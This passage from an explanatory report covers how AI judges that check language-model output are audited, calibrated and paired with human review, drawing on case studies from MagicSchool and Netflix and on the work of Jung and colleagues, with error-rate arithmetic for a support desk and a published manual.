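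The gain in any single use is less certain. The method beat a random subset in only 53.8% of individual trials, and with 50 labels it had almost no advantage. The method also assumes that the judge differs from other AI models in roughly the way it differs from people, which may not hold if the models share a misconception.

Metric Match is suited to deciding early whether a judge is worth developing. It doesn't estimate α, β or the success rate. The shop also can't use it to pick the 299 replies for the direct test, because that calculation requires a random sample.

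### Auditing a checker

In October 2026, Google published advice on auditing AI judges. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), Google recommends scoring the same output several times to see whether the judge is stable, comparing the judge with experts using a measure that corrects for chance, and using more than one judge. Separate judges can each score one criterion, so that polished writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy, and at least two different models should score the same output.

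The comparison with experts is the most valuable part, though the shop needs α and β from it as well as a chance-corrected score. Google also suggests that comparing models can help a team notice when evaluation is getting worse, without immediate human review. This works when only one model changes, but it doesn't catch errors that both models make.

Another Google guide, Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, recommends testing a judge on 30 to 50 examples that people have rated. That is enough to find a badly written rubric, but far too few examples to show that the judge meets a high target. If 10 of the 50 examples are bad and the judge rejects all 10, its α could still be as high as 26%.

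Fiedler's checklist for reporting results fills some of these gaps. A report should state whether its figures are raw or corrected, how many outputs people labelled, and whether those outputs came from the system under test. It should give β, α and β − α with confidence intervals, and its claims should be weaker when β − α is low. A shop could ask for the same details from a company selling it a support system with a "99% pass rate".

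A checker that passes its audit can still get worse when its model, the policy or the customers' questions change, so the labelling has to continue. Netflix uses an AI judge to screen the short texts that explain its recommendations. FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026) reports that people there regrade about 300 outputs a week and readjust the judge if it has drifted. If a shop drew 300 sent replies at random each week and all were good, it could barely claim that at least 99% of that week's replies were good. One bad reply would lower that figure to 98.4%.

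## When should a person decide?

In selective checking, the checker accepts or rejects a reply only when it is confident, and passes the rest to a person instead of guessing. It decides fewer replies but gets a larger share of them right. This works only if the checker is more likely to be right when it is more confident, and if the person judges the remaining replies better than the checker would.

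### How to set the confidence threshold

Models tend to overestimate how likely their verdicts are to be right, both in the probability they assign to a verdict and in the number they give when asked how sure they are. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo predict which of two AI answers people would prefer. On one benchmark it was right 72% of the time, and both measures of confidence differed from its actual accuracy by an average of about 22 percentage points.

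The researchers instead had the model imitate several human raters:

1. They collected up to five example judgements from each of up to five people.
2. The model judged each new pair once per person, with that person's examples in the prompt.
3. A program averaged the model's probabilities for each answer. The answer with the higher average became the verdict, and that average became the confidence.

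This cut the average gap to 9.5 points. With random labels on the examples, the gap was only 11.3 points, so most of the gain seems to come from averaging over several prompts, not from imitating real people.

The threshold comes from a separate set of about 500 pairs that people have judged. For example, it might be chosen so that the judge disagrees with people on at most 10% of the pairs it decides.

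1. A program starts with a very high threshold and counts the disagreements among the labelled pairs above it.
2. It calculates the highest true disagreement rate that is consistent with this count, at 90% confidence. For 5 disagreements in 100 pairs, that is about 9.1%.
3. If the result is within the 10% limit, the program lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the test.
4. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed. Six disagreements in 100 pairs would fail.

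Jung and colleagues prove that this procedure has at least a 90% chance of finding a threshold that meets the limit. The proof requires the labelled pairs to be a random sample of the kind of pairs the judge will see later. The confidence measure doesn't have to be accurate, but the judge will decide fewer pairs if it is poor.

To save money, the researchers arranged three judges from cheapest to most expensive. When a judge's confidence was too low, the pair went to the next, stronger model, and the system gave no verdict if the last judge's confidence was also too low. On summaries of online posts, with a target of 90% agreement, the three judges decided 55.7% of the pairs and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data. When the researchers used GPT-4 Turbo alone, with a confidence threshold that looked good enough on the labelled pairs, it met the target in only 47.5% of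 the splits.

A higher target for agreement leaves more pairs for a person to decide. In a test where the labelled answers and the new ones came from different models, the system decided 91% of pairs at a target of 75% agreement, 55% at 85%, and 32% at 90%. It still met each target in more than 90% of the splits, although the proof doesn't cover a change of models.

A shop can't use this guarantee unchanged to decide which replies to send unread, because it covers confident acceptances and rejections together. If 90% of the replies are good, a checker that confidently accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time. The shop should therefore apply the procedure only to replies the checker accepts, which limits the share of wrong replies among those sent unread. To show with 90% confidence that at least 99% of these replies are good, it needs at least 230 labelled replies above the threshold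 with none wrong, or 388 with one wrong.

Several papers build on this idea. *SCOPE* (2026) combines a judge's preferences from both orders of the two answers, so that position bias isn't mistaken for confidence. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain items to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which lets the judge decide more items. The error rate stayed at or below the target in every configuration tested, but the paper leaves subjective judgements to future work. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) applies selective judging to conversations. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) handles more than two candidates by making a shortlist that very probably contains the one people prefer, then choosing from it only if the choice is reliable enough.

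None of these methods helps a person find errors the checker is sure about. A rule that escalates doubtful cases would miss these errors, and a second AI opinion would usually confirm them, because other models tend to repeat a judge's most confident mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. The labelled set includes these errors, so the guarantee still holds, but if there are too many, no threshold will meet the target.

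### MagicSchool's false alarms

Many companies have people review everything a checker flags, not just the cases where its confidence is low. If real failures are rare, most of those flags will be false.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes 21 checkers used at MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools. Each checker looks for one kind of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis, excessive praise or a reply that breaks off. The checkers send flags to analysts, who decide whether the product needs to change. The checkers don't block anything, and a separate system moderates conversations as they happen.

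Over six months, the checkers made 2.5 million evaluations and reported 140,000 failures. A second model re-examined these failures and confirmed only 6% of them. In one incident, a vendor upgraded the model behind the factual-accuracy checker, and the pass rate fell from 97% to 11% in a day. Staff had to investigate to establish that only the measurement had changed.

The company made three changes:

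- **Unanimous panels.** The same model checks a response up to five times, and the response reaches the analysts' main queue only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most responses need only one run. Split verdicts go on a lower-priority list.
- **A model for each check.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best on many questions of tone and teaching, and GPT-5.4 on structure and mathematics.
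- **Softer rubrics.** Many rubrics now require a failure to be unambiguous, or to dominate the response. The old rubric for excessive praise failed any response with three phrases of strong praise close together. The new one requires at least five, and the praise must visibly displace the teaching.

The team tested the changes on 2,482 responses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written to difficult invented prompts.

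| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Real failures among them | 24 | 43 |
| Share of flags that were real | 0.6% | 48.9% |
| Planted severe failures caught, by checker | 73–100% | 100% |

The number of real failures found may have risen less than it appears. People read all 88 later flags, but the team used fixed rules to dismiss many of the earlier ones, which may have discarded some real failures. The paper is also inconsistent about 20 flags for incomplete answers, which are listed as false in one place and real in another. Only "false" fits the total of 43 real failures, because two other checkers account for 30 and another 20 would make 50. The team chose its settings using the same 2,482 responses, so results on new ones could be worse.

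The company did not fully measure the effect of each change separately. For three checkers, running the same rubric three times instead of once cut flags by about 40%. If false alarms were independent between runs, nearly all of them would have disappeared, so the model must often repeat them. The team's records suggest that the rubrics made the biggest difference.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

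If a share π of outputs are faulty, and a checker flags a share *c* of the faulty outputs and a share *f* of the good ones, the share of flags that are real is

π*c* / (π*c* + (1 − π)*f*)

The 21 checkers gave about 52,100 verdicts on the 2,482 responses. At first, 3,978 of these were false alarms, which makes *f* about 7.6%. The analysts confirmed fewer than one real failure per 1,000 verdicts, so there were 166 false alarms for each real flag. The same *f* might be tolerable if failures were common. The changes cut *f* to about 0.09%, close to the rate of real failures, and about half the flags were then real.

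On a support desk, too, the share of rejections that are justified falls as the writer improves. With the shop's usual checker (β = 0.95, α = 0.30), 61% of rejections are justified if the writer is right 90% of the time, but only 12% are if the writer is right 99% of the time. In the second case, whoever reads the rejected replies will mostly be reading good ones.

### What planted failures cannot show

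Rohlfs and colleagues used 570 planted failures to check that the softer rubrics still caught serious problems. In one, the response gave feedback on an essay and ignored the student's statement about self-harm. The final checkers caught all 570, but this is weak evidence that they would catch less obvious failures.

The team kept only unambiguous cases. For most checkers, it also dropped any case on which AI judges and people disagreed, which removed the failures that AI judges tend to miss. The sets were also small, so a checker that catches 12 out of 12 failures could still have a true catch rate as low as 73.5%, even for failures of the kind the team kept.

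Requiring every run on a panel to agree before flagging a failure mostly loses moderate failures. If each run catches a severe failure 99% of the time, five independent runs all catch it 95% of the time. If each run catches a subtler failure 60% of the time, all five catch it only 8% of the time. A test made up of severe failures would not reveal this loss. Planted cases also can't cover kinds of failure nobody has thought of, so MagicSchool relies on user feedback to find them.

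Rohlfs and colleagues warn against using their unanimity rule for moderation that protects users directly. If the rule were used to screen replies, it would release a reply whenever any run accepted it. If each run independently accepted 30% of bad replies (α = 0.30), a panel of three would release 66% of them.

### Netflix shows nothing when in doubt

Netflix uses its checker as a gate for one-sentence explanations that compare a recommended title with something the member has watched. FORSMILE reports that the company described the system on its technology blog on 14 October 2026, including the rule that a doubtful explanation should not appear. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

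Each explanation has to meet three criteria, each checked by a separate judge. If it fails one, the writer gets the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times. If it still fails, the system drops the explanation. Over 75% of explanations passed. Dropping the rest does little harm, because the title can appear without an explanation, while a misleading one damages trust. A support desk can't drop a customer's question so easily, so it has to send doubtful replies to a person.

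People set the standard for the judges. Netflix's writing experts defined the criteria, and raters labelled about 900 explanations and gave a reason for each failure. An AI model then rewrote the judges' rubrics to correct both wrong verdicts and rejections for the wrong reason, since the writer acts on the reasons the judges give.

Each week, at least three people regraded each of about 300 explanations. The sample included explanations that passed at once, ones that passed after revision and ones the system dropped, with extra weight on new titles. The majority label counted as correct. An alert goes off if the judge's score on any measure falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. The engineers then retune the rubric, but a person must approve the new version before it goes live, and the old one stays available. No alert occurred during the main five-week test,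 so the company has not yet tried this retuning process on live traffic.

The alert compares the judge with human raters, not with a fixed target. Suppose three raters catch 95%, 85% and 75% of the bad explanations. Their average is 85% and the standard deviation is 10 points, so a judge that caught only 65% would not trigger an alert. A team with a fixed target would also need a fixed limit on α.

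The weekly reading also revealed problems that the agreement scores did not show. Some explanations met every criterion but were confusing, and others compared stand-up specials that had similar labels but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem recurred, the experts revised the guidelines, which changed the instructions for both the raters and the judges.

In the five-week test, members who saw explanations watched 0.2% more titles that were new to them than members who saw none, and 0.3% more of their sessions ended with something to watch. The explanations were therefore useful, but the results don't show how many were wrong, and Kong and colleagues do not publish the judges' error rates.

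### How reliable is the person?

People disagree more on the cases that a selective checker escalates to them than on the cases it decides itself. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human judgements on each of 600 pairs. On average, 90% of people sided with the majority on pairs the AI judges decided, compared with 81.5% on pairs they escalated. If only one person reviews an escalated case, the decision may therefore depend a good deal on who that person is.

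Training can make reviewers more consistent. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which describes another Netflix system, the company's writers needed eight practice rounds of about 50 synopses each before they interpreted the rubric consistently.

A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict may also defer to it. In Zheng and colleagues' study, people were willing to change their choice in 34% of the cases where GPT-4 disagreed with them. They were comparing chatbot answers rather than protecting a company from false promises, but if the same rate held for the shop, a reviewer who would catch 95% of bad replies when working alone would catch only about 63% of those the checker had accepted. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that experts who test an AI judge should grade independently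 and never see its scores, though the research team has not yet carried out that stage.

It is less clear how much false alarms reduce reviewers' vigilance. MagicSchool reports that false alarms took up analysts' time, but does not report that analysts began to dismiss real failures. Rohlfs and colleagues also mention research in which product warnings made people more vigilant.

To measure both effects on its own staff, a shop can hide the checker's verdict in a random half of the reviews and compare the results. It can also mix in replies it knows are wrong, including some the checker accepted. Reviewers can still see the relevant policy clause and the order record, which help them decide without revealing the checker's verdict.

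### A support desk and a published manual

A support desk can have people read every reply, only the ones the checker rejected, or the rejected ones plus the accepted ones it was least sure about. The table compares these options for 1,000 replies from a writer that is right 90% of the time, with the same checker as before. It assumes that the reviewer corrects 90% of the bad replies and spoils 1% of the good ones. For the last option, it also assumes that the least certain quarter of accepted replies contains 69% of the bad ones. That figure is a best case from a shopping assistant in *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel* (Shivaram and Kale, 2026), where reviewing 25% of cases caught up to 69% of the AI's mistakes.

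| What people read | Replies read | Wrong replies sent | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (115 customers get no reply) | 0 | 30 | 96.6% |
| Rejected replies | 115 | 37 | 96.3% |
| Rejected and least certain replies | 336 | 21 | 97.9% |
| Every reply | 1,000 | 19 | 98.1% |

If a person reads only the rejected replies, every customer gets an answer, but the 30 bad replies that the checker accepted still go out. Having the person also read the replies the checker is least certain about comes close to full review for a third of the work, if the shop's checker can match that best case. Even full review falls short of 99%, because the reviewer makes mistakes too. The shop could get closer by also escalating replies where a mistake would do more harm. For example, a person could approve any refund above a certain amount, however confident the checker is.

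Reading a random sample of 50 of the 885 accepted replies would find, on average, fewer than two of the 30 bad ones, usually after the customers had received them. But the checker's confidence doesn't affect which replies are sampled, so sampling can reveal errors that escalation never would. A support desk therefore needs both sampling and escalation.

For a published manual, full review is usually worth the cost. The company pays for it once, an error reaches every reader until someone corrects it, and nobody is waiting for a reply. The checker can serve as a second reader. If a manual makes 400 statements and 4 are wrong, the same checker would raise about 23 complaints, 3 of them correct. An editor can look up all 23 in an afternoon.

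The editor should read the manual before seeing what the checker flagged. Suppose the checker misses 30% of the errors and an editor working alone catches 90%. If their mistakes are independent, the two would together miss only 3%. If the editor reads only the statements that the checker flagged, at least 30% of the errors stay in the manual.
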